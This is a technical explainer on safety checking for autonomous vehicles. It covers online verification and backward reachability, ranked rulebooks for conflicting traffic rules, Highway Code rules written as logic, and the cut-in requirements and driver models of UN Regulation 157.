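The team repeated both scenes with three planners. One of them ignored all other road users, to imitate a learning system that hasn't yet learned to avoid collisions. The checker kept the car from hitting anyone. At the junction, the car braked at up to 6 m/s² and then waited for less than two seconds. In the scene with the pedestrian, it averaged 6.36 m/s, slightly faster than the 6.09 m/s it averaged with a planner that took others into account, but the checker had to keep intervening and the ride was rougher.

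Pek and Althoff also carried out 127 driving experiments with a real BMW. In one, a deliberately unsafe planner made the car swerve from side to side at random and accelerate towards a foam car, but the BMW switched to its fail-safe path and stopped just in front of it. In another, a simulated vehicle cut in from the next lane and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. In a third, the BMW swerved around a foam pedestrian with a sideways acceleration of 4.8 m/s², the highest in any of the experiments. Verification took between 13 and 26 milliseconds in these three cases. The car remained safe in all 127 experiments, but the traffic was much simpler than in the recordings, and the other road users' movements were simulated.

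### How often the checker intervened

To find out how often the checker would interrupt ordinary driving, Pek and Althoff recorded four drives on a 17-kilometre route into Munich in afternoon commuter traffic. A person drove, and the checker later assessed the driver's inputs as if they were a planner's. On the drive with the most interventions, verification failed in 101 of 6,157 checks, or 1.64%. Pek and Althoff examined each failure by hand.

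| Reason the check failed | Checks | Was the situation unsafe? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle in front | 26 | Yes |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the lane | 3 | Yes |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the software | 33 | No |
| Optimiser failed to find a fail-safe path | 14 | No |
| Vehicle ahead drove off the edge of the map | 7 | No |

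More than half of the interventions were therefore false alarms. The longest would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. Pek and Althoff conclude that the checker isn't overly conservative and that passengers wouldn't immediately notice even this one. But at the drive's average speed of about 44 km/h, slowing by 30% in that time means braking at about 2 m/s², which most passengers would probably feel.

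The percentage also understates how often a passenger would notice false alarms. The checker ran about four times a second, so if no false alarm lasted longer than 1.75 seconds, the 54 failed checks must have come from at least seven separate episodes. That is an unnecessary slowdown about every three minutes on a 23-minute drive, although this drive was the worst of the four.

Adding right-of-way rules to the software would remove most of these false alarms, but the car would no longer be prepared for a driver who turns across its path without giving way. Each rule added to the prediction makes the checker more permissive and leaves the car less protected against drivers who break that rule.

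*Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) reports that the safety layer made passengers feel safer and more comfortable in user studies with an adaptive cruise control system. The studies did not measure crash rates, so the team's claim that the method could drastically reduce accidents remains a projection.

### Working backwards from a collision

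The Munich software uses forward reachability, which calculates where others could go from where they are now. In *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*, Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2019) object that this makes a car too cautious in close traffic. A car that avoids every place another driver could reach ignores its own ability to see what the driver does and respond. The Munich car does replan in every cycle, but each fail-safe path has to work without any further information.

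In backward reachability, a computer starts with all the states in which two cars are touching and works out which earlier states could lead there. A state counts as unsafe if the other driver has some way of forcing a collision within a set time, whatever the autonomous car does. Programmers build chess endgame tables in much the same way, by working back from checkmate. The unsafe set resembles LaValle's region of inevitable collision, except that the obstacle is a driver who may be trying to hit the car.

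This calculation is a brute-force search through combinations of the two cars' positions and movements. It is far too slow to do while driving, so Leung and colleagues do it in advance and store the results in a table. The planner generates a path three or four times a second, and a controller reads the table 100 times a second.

Earlier controllers of this kind took over completely near the edge of the unsafe set and performed the single best evasive manoeuvre. Leung and colleagues noticed that several actions are often still safe at that point. Their controller chooses whichever safe steering and acceleration keep the car closest to its planned path. If another car drifts over during a lane change, for instance, the autonomous car may only need to move aside a little while it continues the change.

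They tested the controller on a full-size vehicle in a manoeuvre called traffic weaving, in which two cars start side by side and have to swap lanes within a limited distance, as when one is joining a motorway and the other is leaving it. The autonomous car avoided a collision even when the other car behaved carelessly or tried to hit it. The combined system was safer than a controller that only followed the planned path. It was about as safe as one that switched to pure avoidance, and it drove more smoothly.

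This method doesn't assume that other drivers obey traffic law, so it protects against a lawbreaker whose car stays within the model's physical limits. But the table describes only one pair of cars. If it stores 50 values for each variable, every additional variable makes it 50 times larger, and a third car would add several variables. The Munich method can handle a whole junction, but it doesn't protect against some lawbreakers.

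### A checker that is no longer small

Both systems allow manoeuvres that a fixed following distance would forbid. The BMW could continue after it was too late to brake, because it still had room to swerve, and Leung and colleagues' car could change lanes right beside another. Allowing such manoeuvres requires a far more complicated checker. The safety monitor on Carnegie Mellon's APD evaluated five conditions in a loop, while the Munich checker relies on a map, traffic rules, a model of how each kind of road user moves, and an optimiser that sometimes fails.

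The part that proposes fail-safe paths needs less trust than the part that checks them, as in the two-channel design that Koopman and colleagues patented. Engineers could treat the optimiser as another doer and focus on verifying the predicted areas and the test of whether a path crosses them. That would still be a much larger task than verifying the APD's loop. Pek's directions for future work include a safety layer that complies with ASIL D, the strictest grade in ISO 26262.

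Computing time affects progress more than safety, because the car continues along its last verified path if an answer is late. In busy traffic, late answers could make it stop repeatedly. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff address this by starting with a quick, rough, cautious check and refining it if time allows. When many road users are nearby, the car may have to rely on the rough check and drive more cautiously.

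The traffic rules in the Munich software mainly describe what other people may do. An autonomous car also has to obey traffic law itself, and sometimes it can't follow one rule without breaking another.

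## Lists of rules that can conflict: rulebooks and traffic law written as logic

A car that comes up behind the delivery van might have three reasonable rules to follow: don't cross the centre line, keep at least 1 metre from the van, and don't block the traffic behind. The gap between the van and the centre line is narrower than the car, so the car has to break a rule whether it crosses the line to pass or waits and blocks traffic. If the rules form a flat list, in which every rule counts the same, a monitor enforcing it has to reject everything the car could do.

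Engineers could settle this case by adding an exception to the lane rule, but they would need another for the next conflict. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, instead rank the rules so that the software can work out which one to break. They call a ranked set of rules a rulebook. They worked at nuTonomy, a self-driving car developer owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv, and used the method on the company's vehicles.

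### Scores and ranks

Each rule in a rulebook is a function that scores a path. Zero means that the path obeys the rule, and a higher score means a worse violation. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, Censi and colleagues suggest multiplying the time above the limit by the largest excess. A score of 1 for any violation and 0 otherwise would be simpler, but it would count a second at 46 km/h the same as a minute at 90, and it wouldn't favour a small excess over a large one when the car has to break the limit. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that the car still brakes when it can't avoid the impact.

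A rulebook rules out no path completely. If every option is bad, the software still chooses the least bad one.

The ranking is a pre-order, so if rule A is at least as important as rule B, and B as C, then A is at least as important as C. For any two rules, engineers can put one above the other, give them equal rank or leave them incomparable, which means they haven't decided. Path x is at least as good as path y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. If all the rules stand in a single order, the software compares the paths on the top rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie, as in alphabetical order.

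Suppose the oncoming lane is empty and the car behind the van has three candidate paths. The scores in this table are invented, but the distances are realistic for the street.

| Path | Clearance: metres short of 1 m | Centre line: metres over it | Blocking: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| Pass close to the van | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Pass with 1 metre to spare | 0 | 1.25 | 0 |

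Suppose a car can wait and block the road, pass wide by crossing the centre line, or pass close with only 30 centimetres of clearance. Each option breaks one rule, so the car takes the option that breaks the lowest-ranked rule. It waits if the rule against blocking ranks last, passes wide if the centre-line rule ranks last, and passes close if the clearance rule ranks last. Each outcome results from two of the six possible orders.

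Under a strict order, the size of a lower-ranked violation doesn't matter. If the line rule ranks above the blocking rule, the car waits even if the van stays until evening, and even if passing would mean crossing the line by only one centimetre.

### Leaving the ranking unfinished

Engineers don't have to rank every pair of rules. If they put blocking first and leave clearance and the centre line incomparable, both passes beat waiting, but neither beats the other, so the planner may choose either. Censi and colleagues define three operations for completing such a rulebook:

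- To refine it, engineers add a missing priority. Ranking clearance above the line selects the wide pass.
- To aggregate two rules of equal rank, they combine the scores into one, for example with a weighted sum. If clearance counts double, the close pass scores 1.95 and the wide pass wins with 1.25. If the line counts double, the close pass wins by 1.8 to 2.5.
- To augment it, they add a rule below all the others, such as a preference for shorter paths. The new rule decides only between paths that tie on everything else.

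Censi and colleagues prove that none of these operations reverses a preference the rulebook already contains. A government could therefore publish a short national rulebook, and manufacturers could complete it in different ways without reversing its preferences. The proof doesn't cover adding a new rule at the top, which can change any of the earlier preferences.

### What different rankings make a car do

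The nuTonomy team tested several rankings on a Renault Zoe. In one experiment, they gave the planner two simulated vehicles that suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in the car's own lane and one in the opposite lane, both moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed 12.9 metres to stop and couldn't avoid a collision.

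When all collisions counted the same, the planner steered the car into the opposite lane, because the longer path left more room to brake and made the impact slower. When the team gave higher priority to avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault than to avoiding those caused by others, the planner kept the car in its lane and hit the vehicle driving on the wrong side, even though this impact was harder. Censi and colleagues say this kind of ranking captures the idea behind Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, and it is open to the same objection, that it puts avoiding blame before reducing harm.

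*Safety of the Intended Driving Behavior Using Rulebooks* (Collin, Bilka and colleagues, 2021) proposes using a rulebook to meet ISO/PAS 21448, an industry guideline on hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough. Developers following the guideline start by specifying the intended behaviour, which Collin and colleagues consider impossible to do separately for every driving situation. Their example has three rules, highest-ranked first: keep clear of other objects, stay in the lane, and reach the goal in zero time. No car can obey the last rule, but it gives faster paths a better score.

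In one example, an autonomous vehicle approaches a parked car in each of two lanes that differ only in width. The rules rank three candidate paths: stopping behind the parked car, driving straight past too close to it, and moving left to keep clear. In the wide lane, moving left ranks first because the vehicle can do it without crossing the line. In the narrow lane, moving left means crossing the line, so stopping ranks first. Driving straight past ranks last in both lanes.

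The same three rules therefore produce different behaviour in the two lanes, without anyone having to write "if the lane is too narrow, stop". But in the narrow lane the car stops indefinitely. Collin and colleagues call this a logical consequence of the ranking and suggest that developers who don't want it require less clearance at low speed. That would help where the car could squeeze past within its lane, but the gap beside the delivery van is narrower than the car. The example works out on paper what the rules imply, and doesn't test whether a planner can follow them.

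### Breaking as few important rules as possible

A planner still has to find the best path among all those the car could physically drive. This is called minimum-violation planning. In *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021) enforce each rule with a control barrier function, the method that gradually limits a car's drift towards the edge of its lane. They first look for a path that obeys all the rules. If there is none, they let the car break the lowest-ranked rule, but by as little as possible. If that isn't enough, they restore that rule and relax the next one up, then relax both, and so on up the ranking.

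This method needs a complete ranking, although several rules may share a rank. With N ranks, there are up to 2ᴺ combinations to try. Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering the driving rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in about a dozen ranked groups. If all the rules in each group share a rank, there are at most 4,096 combinations. If each of the 200 rules had its own rank, the maximum would be a 61-digit number.

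Xiao and colleagues tested the method in simulation with eight rules on clearance, lane keeping, speed and comfort. In one scene, the car had to pass between a car parked partly in its lane and another moving in the next lane. The required clearance grew with speed, so the car couldn't obey both the clearance rules and the minimum speed. Relaxing the minimum speed, the lowest-ranked rule, produced a path that obeyed every other rule. The minimum-speed violation scored 0.539 on a scale from 0 to 1.

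The team also used the method to judge a hand-drawn path. The path broke only the minimum-speed rule, with a score of 0.682, and failed because the computer had found a path that broke the rule less.

These results came from a version that was given everyone's future positions in advance. A second version, meant for use while driving, could see only 20 metres ahead. In the same scene and with the same ranking, it stopped behind the parked car, because it dropped the minimum-speed rule first and a stationary car broke no other rule. To compare the two versions on a complete drive, the team had to move the parked car slightly out of the way.

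*Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a related problem on a two-lane road. A car starts to overtake a long lorry, and each short stretch of its planned path obeys the rules. Then it reaches a no-overtaking sign while still alongside the lorry, with no room to get back into its lane. A planner that looked further ahead would have kept the car behind the lorry. Ranking the rules only helps the planner choose among the paths that remain, and after an early mistake all of those paths may break a rule.

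Computing time was another obstacle in 2021. The path-following part of the second version took one to two seconds per step, although Xiao and colleagues expected better software to reduce this significantly. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) presents a controller designed to apply a rulebook in real time.

### Turning the Highway Code into assertions

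Before a computer can score or check a traffic rule, somebody has to translate it from the language of the law. Many researchers use temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" (G) and "until" (U) to ordinary logic. Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues (2023), in *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving*, give this example:

G(pedestrian on road → (slow down U pedestrian on pavement)).

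In words, whenever a pedestrian is on the road, the car slows down until she reaches the pavement. In standard temporal logic, "A until B" is true only if B eventually happens, so if she never leaves the road, the car has broken the rule no matter how long it waits.

Signal temporal logic, a version that works with measured quantities, also calculates how far a rule is from being broken. If the speed limit is 30 mph, a car travelling at 28 mph has a margin of 2, and a car travelling at 33 mph has a margin of −3. Xiao and colleagues based their violation scores on this idea, and *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) uses the logic to plan paths under a strict order of rules.

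In *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking*, Harper, Chance and colleagues (2021) translate parts of the UK Highway Code, the official guide to road rules, into assertions, which are logical conditions that a computer can test against a record of the drive. They take one clause at a time, rephrase it as a question, write the question as a logical condition and have people review the result.

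Rule 163 tells drivers not to get too close to the vehicle they intend to overtake. As a question, this becomes whether the car is far enough behind the other vehicle when it begins to cross the centre line. The Code doesn't define "too close" here, so Harper and colleagues chose the car's stopping distance, which they estimate from a table elsewhere in the Code. In metres, with the speed v in miles per hour, it is

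s(v) = 0.3v + (0.058 − 0.011v + 0.015v²),

where the first term is the distance covered while a human driver reacts and the bracket is the braking distance. At 25 mph, s is about 17 metres. The assertion is then

G(car begins to cross the centre line → gap > s(v)).

The word "begins" matters because Harper and colleagues' own logical version applies whenever the car overlaps the line. A car passing the delivery van overlaps the line the whole way, so it would violate that version as soon as it was beside the van.

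Some clauses are much harder to translate into logic. *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (Hawasly, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2022) quotes the Highway Code as asking drivers not to "pull out into traffic so as to cause another driver to slow down". A computer can measure whether the other driver slowed down, but to tell whether the car caused it, the computer also has to know what she would have done if the car had stayed where it was, since she may have braked for a red light. The clause also doesn't say how much slowing counts, and the car has to decide whether to pull out before she reacts.

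An engineer could replace the clause with a minimum gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car pulls out at 5 m/s and accelerates at 2 m/s² in front of a driver travelling at 15 m/s. The car needs 5 seconds to match her speed. In that time it covers 50 metres and she covers 75, so the gap shrinks by 25 metres. If the gap started at 25 metres or more plus a safe following distance, she had no need to slow down. A computer can check that, but it is a different rule from the original clause. A nervous driver may brake with plenty of room, and a driver who swerves round the car hasn't slowed down, even if the gap was too small.

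Other clauses concern the driver's attention and reasoning. Under Rule 163, drivers should also glance into the blind spot if necessary, and not assume that they can follow another vehicle that is overtaking. Harper and colleagues point out that nobody can check compliance with these clauses from the car's movements alone. The software would have to record what it perceived and why it acted.

### What the assertions caught

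Harper and colleagues tested an assertion for Rule 162, which tells drivers to make sure the road ahead is sufficiently clear before overtaking. They modelled the whole manoeuvre to calculate how far away an oncoming car has to be. This distance depends on driving style, because a driver who pulls out sharply and cuts back in early needs less road. In three simulated runs, a car passed a parked vehicle at 25 mph on the same fixed path, while an oncoming car started from a different distance each time. The table shows whether each run satisfied the assertion under three assumptions about the passing car's driving style.

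| Run | Distance to oncoming car | Relaxed | Nominal | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 76.43 m | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Near miss (within 1 m) | 58.33 m | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Collision | 35.63 m | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The check gave the right result every time under the nominal style, which matched the car's actual path. With a relaxed style assumed, it raised a false alarm in the safe run, and with an aggressive one, it failed to flag the near miss. A tester who can't see the car's plans has to guess which style to assume. Three runs on one path are too few to show how often the check would be wrong in traffic.

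In a second test, the team analysed a video from a human-driven car that began to overtake on a road that looked clear. About six seconds later, an oncoming vehicle appeared from behind a dip and a slight bend, and the driver had to pull back in. Three assertions about the distance to that vehicle failed as soon as it became visible. They then passed again for a few frames, because light rain and the vehicle's small size in the picture caused errors in the image software. A monitor that reacted to each frame separately might have cancelled its warning. The team had to assume that everyone was driving at the speed limit, since the video didn't record speeds.

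Recent work covers more of the Code and automates some of the translation. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) turns Rule 125, which advises drivers to adapt their speed to the conditions, into the lowest of four limits, one each for road layout, nearby road users, weather and visibility. If these were 40, 30, 35 and 25 mph, the car should drive at 25. The four limits are the researchers' interpretation of the Code. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) converts traffic rules from ordinary language into Prolog, a programming language based on logic.

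Some systems look up the law during the drive. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes one that retrieves the rules for the current scene and removes every manoeuvre that would break them. In a no-passing zone, for example, it rules out changing lanes to overtake. This is again a flat list, so a car that followed it strictly could get stuck behind a broken-down lorry.

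### Does the list grow into a full specification?

A complete ranking picks a best path in every situation, as a full performance specification does. Collin and colleagues write that their three rules "fully specified the desired driving behavior" on their simple roads. The lists also get long. Censi and colleagues' working software had about 15 rules for a limited area, but they estimate that full coverage would take 200, including rules for rare cases such as not scaring farm animals. Harper and colleagues expect a single Highway Code rule to need five to ten assertions, so 100 rules for car drivers would need 500 to 1,000.

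One advantage of rulebooks is that even 200 rules are far fewer than the situations a car can meet. Separate rules for parked vehicles, pedestrians and lane lines can be applied together on a street that has all three, without anyone having to describe that street. Engineers also don't have to rank each of the 19,900 pairs of rules individually. Ranking a dozen groups of rules determines the order of most pairs, and rules within a group can stay unranked.

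That is a good answer for the ranks, but much of the difficulty is in the scores. Somebody has to decide how much clearance a cyclist needs at each speed and when waiting counts as blocking traffic. These numbers matter a great deal under a strict order, because falling a centimetre short on a high-ranked rule outweighs any delay.

The ranking may not stay fixed either. Collin and colleagues see it as an advantage that one ranking applies in every scenario. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous driving, lets the ranking change with the scenario, because an ambulance on duty may need to drive against the traffic. It also adjusts a default ranking by swapping groups of rules until the results agree better with people's judgements of sample paths. A few such variations are manageable, but if every unusual scene needed its own ranking, engineers would again have to specify behaviour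 case by case.

Ranking the rules also makes checking harder. A path that crosses the centre line may be the best available or a needless violation, and the only way to find out is to search for a better path. Xiao and colleagues' pass/fail test runs this search, and it rejects a path even if the alternative is only slightly better. They suggest a "provisional pass" for such cases.

It would be more practical for the checker to enforce a few absolute rules, such as not hitting people and not passing a stopped school bus, and for the planner to rank the other rules. Collin and colleagues suggest something similar for testing, where a path might fail if it breaks either of the top two rules. However, their second rule is to stay in the lane, and a checker that enforced it on the road would keep the car behind the van. The planner should therefore be allowed to cross the centre line for a good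 reason.

Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulations, not engineers, should set the rankings that affect safety and liability after a public debate, and that manufacturers should decide the rest. In 2023, Mehdipour and colleagues found no consensus on how far autonomous vehicles should follow ranked rules. According to Collin and colleagues, Singapore's technical reference for autonomous vehicles states that traffic rules can conflict and advises developers to rank them and violate them as little as possible.

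## UN Regulation 157: prohibitions beside a model of a competent driver

Censi and colleagues wanted governments to set the rules that matter most for safety, and governments have already done so for one kind of automated car. UN Regulation 157 applies to automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on motorways while the driver does something else but stays ready to take over. Governments agreed to it in June 2020, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties. The original version had a speed limit of 60 km/h and no provision for lane changes. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) records that an amendment in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added lane changes. It also lists two further changes that go to a vote in March 2027, which concern safety management and approval procedures rather than how the car drives.

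The system may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. This excludes streets like the one in the delivery van example, where the lane rule needed many exceptions.

### Limits, outcomes and a benchmark

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the text of the 2023 amendment, mixes safety envelopes with prohibited outcomes and a performance benchmark.

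| Requirement | Main examples | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Safety envelope | Stay inside the lane markings; keep a minimum following distance | Measurements of position, distance and speed |
| Prohibited outcome | Cause no collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable | A way to decide which collisions were preventable |
| Performance benchmark | Do at least as well as a competent and careful human driver | A model of that driver |

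The lane rule forbids the outer edge of the front tyre from unintentionally crossing the outer edge of the lane marking. It sets no buffer inside the line, so the manufacturer has to choose one that leaves enough room to correct a drift. A car with suitable sensors at the front, sides and rear may cross the line on purpose to change lanes, avoid a collision, make way for an emergency vehicle or get round an obstacle that partly blocks the lane. It may go round an obstacle only if an ordinary lane change is impossible and the manoeuvre adds no risk, while a car without those sensors has to stop instead.

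At up to 60 km/h, the minimum following distance is the car's speed multiplied by a time gap. For passenger cars, the time gap rises from 1 second at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h, which gives 26.7 metres. With the cautious values used earlier (a response time of 0.5 seconds and comfortable braking at 4 m/s²), Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) would require about 30 metres at 60 km/h. Above 60 km/h, the law of the country where the car is driving applies. If another car cuts in and shortens the following distance, the system must restore it at the next opportunity, without harsh braking except in an emergency.

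A monitor can enforce both limits during the drive. It can't do the same with the rule that the system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", because that rule doesn't say which action to reject. The regulation makes it more definite for a few situations:

- the car must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane from any speed at which it operates;
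- it must not hit a vehicle ahead that brakes as hard as it can, unless that vehicle has just cut in too close;
- at up to 60 km/h, it must not hit a pedestrian who is in plain view and crossing at no more than 5 km/h;
- it must not hit a vehicle that cuts in, if the gap satisfies a formula.

In conditions these rules don't specify, the system must reduce risk at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could. The regulation also defines unreasonable risk by comparison with a carefully driven manual car.

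The fallback response begins with a request for the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car waits at least 10 seconds after the request, then slows to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s², and switches on its hazard lights. After a severe failure, the car may begin this manoeuvre at once. A system that operates above 60 km/h must also be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, so that the car doesn't have to stop in fast traffic if it can reach a safer place.

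### A cut-in, worked through

The formula for cut-ins uses the time to collision, which is the gap between the cars divided by the speed at which it is closing. The car must avoid a collision if

time to collision > v_rel/(2 × 6) + 0.35,

where v_rel is the closing speed in metres per second. The measurement takes place when the other car's front wheel is 30 cm over the line. Multiplying both sides by v_rel turns the condition into a distance, v_rel²/12 + 0.35·v_rel. That is the distance the car needs to match the other car's speed if it waits 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s².

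Suppose an automated car is travelling at 60 km/h when a car at 30 km/h moves into its lane. The closing speed is 8.33 m/s, so under the formula the automated car has to avoid a collision if the time to collision exceeds 1.04 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of 8.7 metres. A gap of 10 metres meets that condition. If the gap is only 8 metres, the car still has to brake but does not have to avoid the impact. Braking as the formula assumes, it hits the other car at a closing speed of about 10 km/h.

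The regulation's model of a careful human driver starts earlier but reacts more slowly. In a cut-in, the model driver:

- notices a possible cut-in when the other car is more than 37.5 cm from the centre of its lane, because cars normally wander that far;
- takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk;
- takes another 0.75 seconds to start braking;
- builds up to 7.6 m/s² (0.774 g) over 0.6 seconds;
- regards the situation as dangerous only if the time to collision is under 2 seconds.

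In the example, the gap closes by 9.6 metres before the driver brakes, by 4.5 metres while the braking builds up and by 2.4 metres at full braking. The driver therefore needs a gap of 16.5 metres when the other car leaves its normal wandering zone.

To compare this with the formula, suppose the other car is 2 metres wide and starts in the centre of a 3.5-metre lane. It has to move 1.05 metres sideways to put a wheel 30 cm over the line. The table gives the smallest gap at that point from which a collision is still preventable, assuming the automated car has not yet slowed down.

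| Sideways speed of the other car | Formula | Careful driver |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 8.7 m | 5.3 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 8.7 m | 10.9 m |
| 1.8 m/s | No requirement | 13.4 m |

At 1 m/s, the formula is stricter because it requires the car to prevent some collisions that the human driver couldn't. During a slow drift, the human does better because he has been watching the other car for over a second before it crosses the line. At 1.8 m/s, the other car reaches the line in 0.58 seconds. The formula applies only if the sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, so the human benchmark has to apply instead. That benchmark arguably applies to slow drifts too, in which case the car must meet whichever standard is stricter.

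The 2-second threshold works less well at motorway speeds. Suppose the model driver's 0.75-second delay begins only when the time to collision falls to 2 seconds. At 60 km/h, approaching a car travelling at 10 km/h, the driver then has 27.8 metres and needs 27.2 to avoid a collision. At 130 km/h, approaching a car travelling at 40 km/h, he has 50 metres and needs 67. On that reading, he would hit the slower car however far ahead it had pulled out, and the collision would count as unpreventable.

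The same model covers two other situations, a vehicle ahead that brakes suddenly and one that swerves away to reveal an obstacle. RSS can excuse a follower that hits the revealed obstacle, but under Regulation 157 the outcome depends on whether the careful driver would have stopped. That driver follows 2 seconds behind, or 33 metres at 60 km/h. The regulation allows the automated car to follow at 26.7 metres, but at that distance it has to react faster than the careful driver to avoid the same collisions.

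### The Fuzzy Safety Model

Careful drivers often ease off before a situation becomes an emergency, but the regulation's first driver model either brakes hard or does nothing. Mattas, Albano and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre proposed the Fuzzy Safety Model, which brakes in proportion to the danger, in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022). The regulation's 2023 text includes it as a second way to decide which collisions are preventable. "Fuzzy" refers to a kind of logic in which a statement such as "this gap is unsafe" can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1.

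In a cut-in, the model brakes only if the other car would reach the automated car's path before the automated car had driven past. In that case, it compares the gap with two distances. The longer one lets the automated car stop with comfortable braking of 4 m/s² even if the other car brakes at 7 m/s². The shorter one requires the model's maximum braking of 6 m/s². Both include a reaction time of 0.75 seconds. As the gap shrinks from the longer distance to the shorter one, the braking rises steadily from zero to 4 m/s². If a second calculation, which assumes that the other car keeps its speed, also indicates danger, the braking rises towards 6 m/s².

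With the automated car at 60 km/h and the other car at 30 km/h, the Fuzzy Safety Model starts to brake gently at a gap of 46 metres. It brakes at 4 m/s² at 33 metres, harder below 15 metres, and at 6 m/s² at 12 metres or less. RSS, with the parameters Mattas and colleagues gave it, would require 6 m/s² as soon as the gap was under 37 metres and the cars were also too close sideways. At 37 metres, the Fuzzy Safety Model brakes at only 2.7 m/s².

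These distances depend heavily on the parameters. Mattas and colleagues set comfortable braking at 3 m/s² in their own tests, which would make the model start braking at 58 metres instead of 46. The model also includes its 2-metre safety distance twice, once in the safe distance and once in the comparison with the gap (*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

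### How the models compare

Mattas and colleagues simulated cut-ins with the regulation's formula, its careful driver model, RSS and the Fuzzy Safety Model, with the automated car travelling at 10 to 130 km/h. For each pair of vehicle speeds, they combined 60 starting distances with 18 sideways speeds, giving 1,080 cases, and recorded which ones ended in a collision. They also compared the models, except the regulation's formula, when the vehicle in front braked or swerved away.

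The formula and the careful driver failed in similar cut-ins. RSS and the Fuzzy Safety Model avoided more collisions than either when the other car started far ahead and drifted over slowly. For example, an automated car is travelling at 60 km/h behind a car that is 50 metres ahead and travelling at 10 km/h. The slower car starts 80 cm from the line and drifts towards it at 0.5 m/s. It takes 2.2 seconds to get 30 cm over the line, and by then the gap has shrunk to 19.4 metres. Under the formula, the collision is unpreventable because the gap is less than 20.9 metres, but a driver who began braking when the drift started would have had ample room.

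The careful driver's poor result in slow cut-ins may come partly from how Mattas and colleagues modelled the driver. In the regulation, the driver needs 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, whereas in their description, the driver waits until the other car has moved 72 cm beyond its wandering zone. The two are equivalent when the other car moves sideways at 1.8 m/s, the fastest speed they tested, but at 0.5 m/s their driver notices the danger about a second later than the regulation's.

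RSS avoided some collisions that the Fuzzy Safety Model didn't, because whenever it brakes, it brakes fully from the start. But it also caused some that every other model avoided. In these cases, the other car was only just ahead, much slower, and moving across so gradually that the automated car would have been past before their paths met. RSS made the automated car brake, and the other car ran into it. The Fuzzy Safety Model's first check prevents this by letting the car drive on. The collisions that the Fuzzy Safety Model couldn't avoid were roughly the ones that none of the other three models could avoid.

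Counting avoided collisions would be a poor way to rank the models, because the simulations give a car that cuts across a few metres ahead at 1.8 m/s as much weight as an ordinary lane change, and adding more of either would change the score. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) uses the same four models to show that the effect of the scenario mix also depends on which system is being tested.

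Mattas and colleagues took their evidence about real drivers from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. In three examples, the driver behind slowed gently before the car cutting in had reached the lane line, which supports their argument that a model of a careful driver should anticipate danger. Because the recordings contain no crashes, they can show that a model wrongly classifies a collision as unpreventable, but not that it overestimates what a driver can do. Mattas and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small, and they did not use it to calibrate their parameters.

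Neither of the regulation's driver models matched human behaviour in near-crashes, which are a harder test. In simulations of 38 near-crash cut-ins from an American study of everyday driving, one model generally reacted later than the human drivers and the other reacted much earlier. If the benchmark reacts too late, collisions that people would avoid count as acceptable. Reacting too early sets a higher standard than the careful human driver the benchmark is supposed to represent, which may be good for safety but needs a different justification.

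### Preventable by whom?

In the example with the gap of 8 metres, the automated car would have avoided the collision if it had been travelling more slowly, braked half a second earlier or had better brakes. Almost all collisions are preventable if the car can start preparing early enough, but hardly any are in the last tenth of a second. To decide which collisions the car should have prevented, a regulator needs a performance model that specifies how fast the car may reasonably have been going, when it should have noticed the danger, how quickly it should have reacted and how hard it should have braked.

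LaValle's region of inevitable collision depends on physics instead of a driver's skill, but it shows only when a collision can no longer be avoided, not whether the car should have acted before then. Calculating it also requires an assumption about how well the car can brake and steer.

*A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) estimates the probability that a skilled, attentive driver would fail to avoid a collision, and classes the collision as preventable if that probability is below 0.5. For example, if the vehicle ahead loses 85% of its speed at an average of 5 m/s², a collision is preventable at initial speeds of 10 or 20 m/s but not at 30 m/s or more. The word "preventable" does not determine the threshold, and a threshold of 0.1 would excuse many more collisions, because an automated vehicle would be expected to avoid only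 those that the driver would avoid more than nine times in ten.

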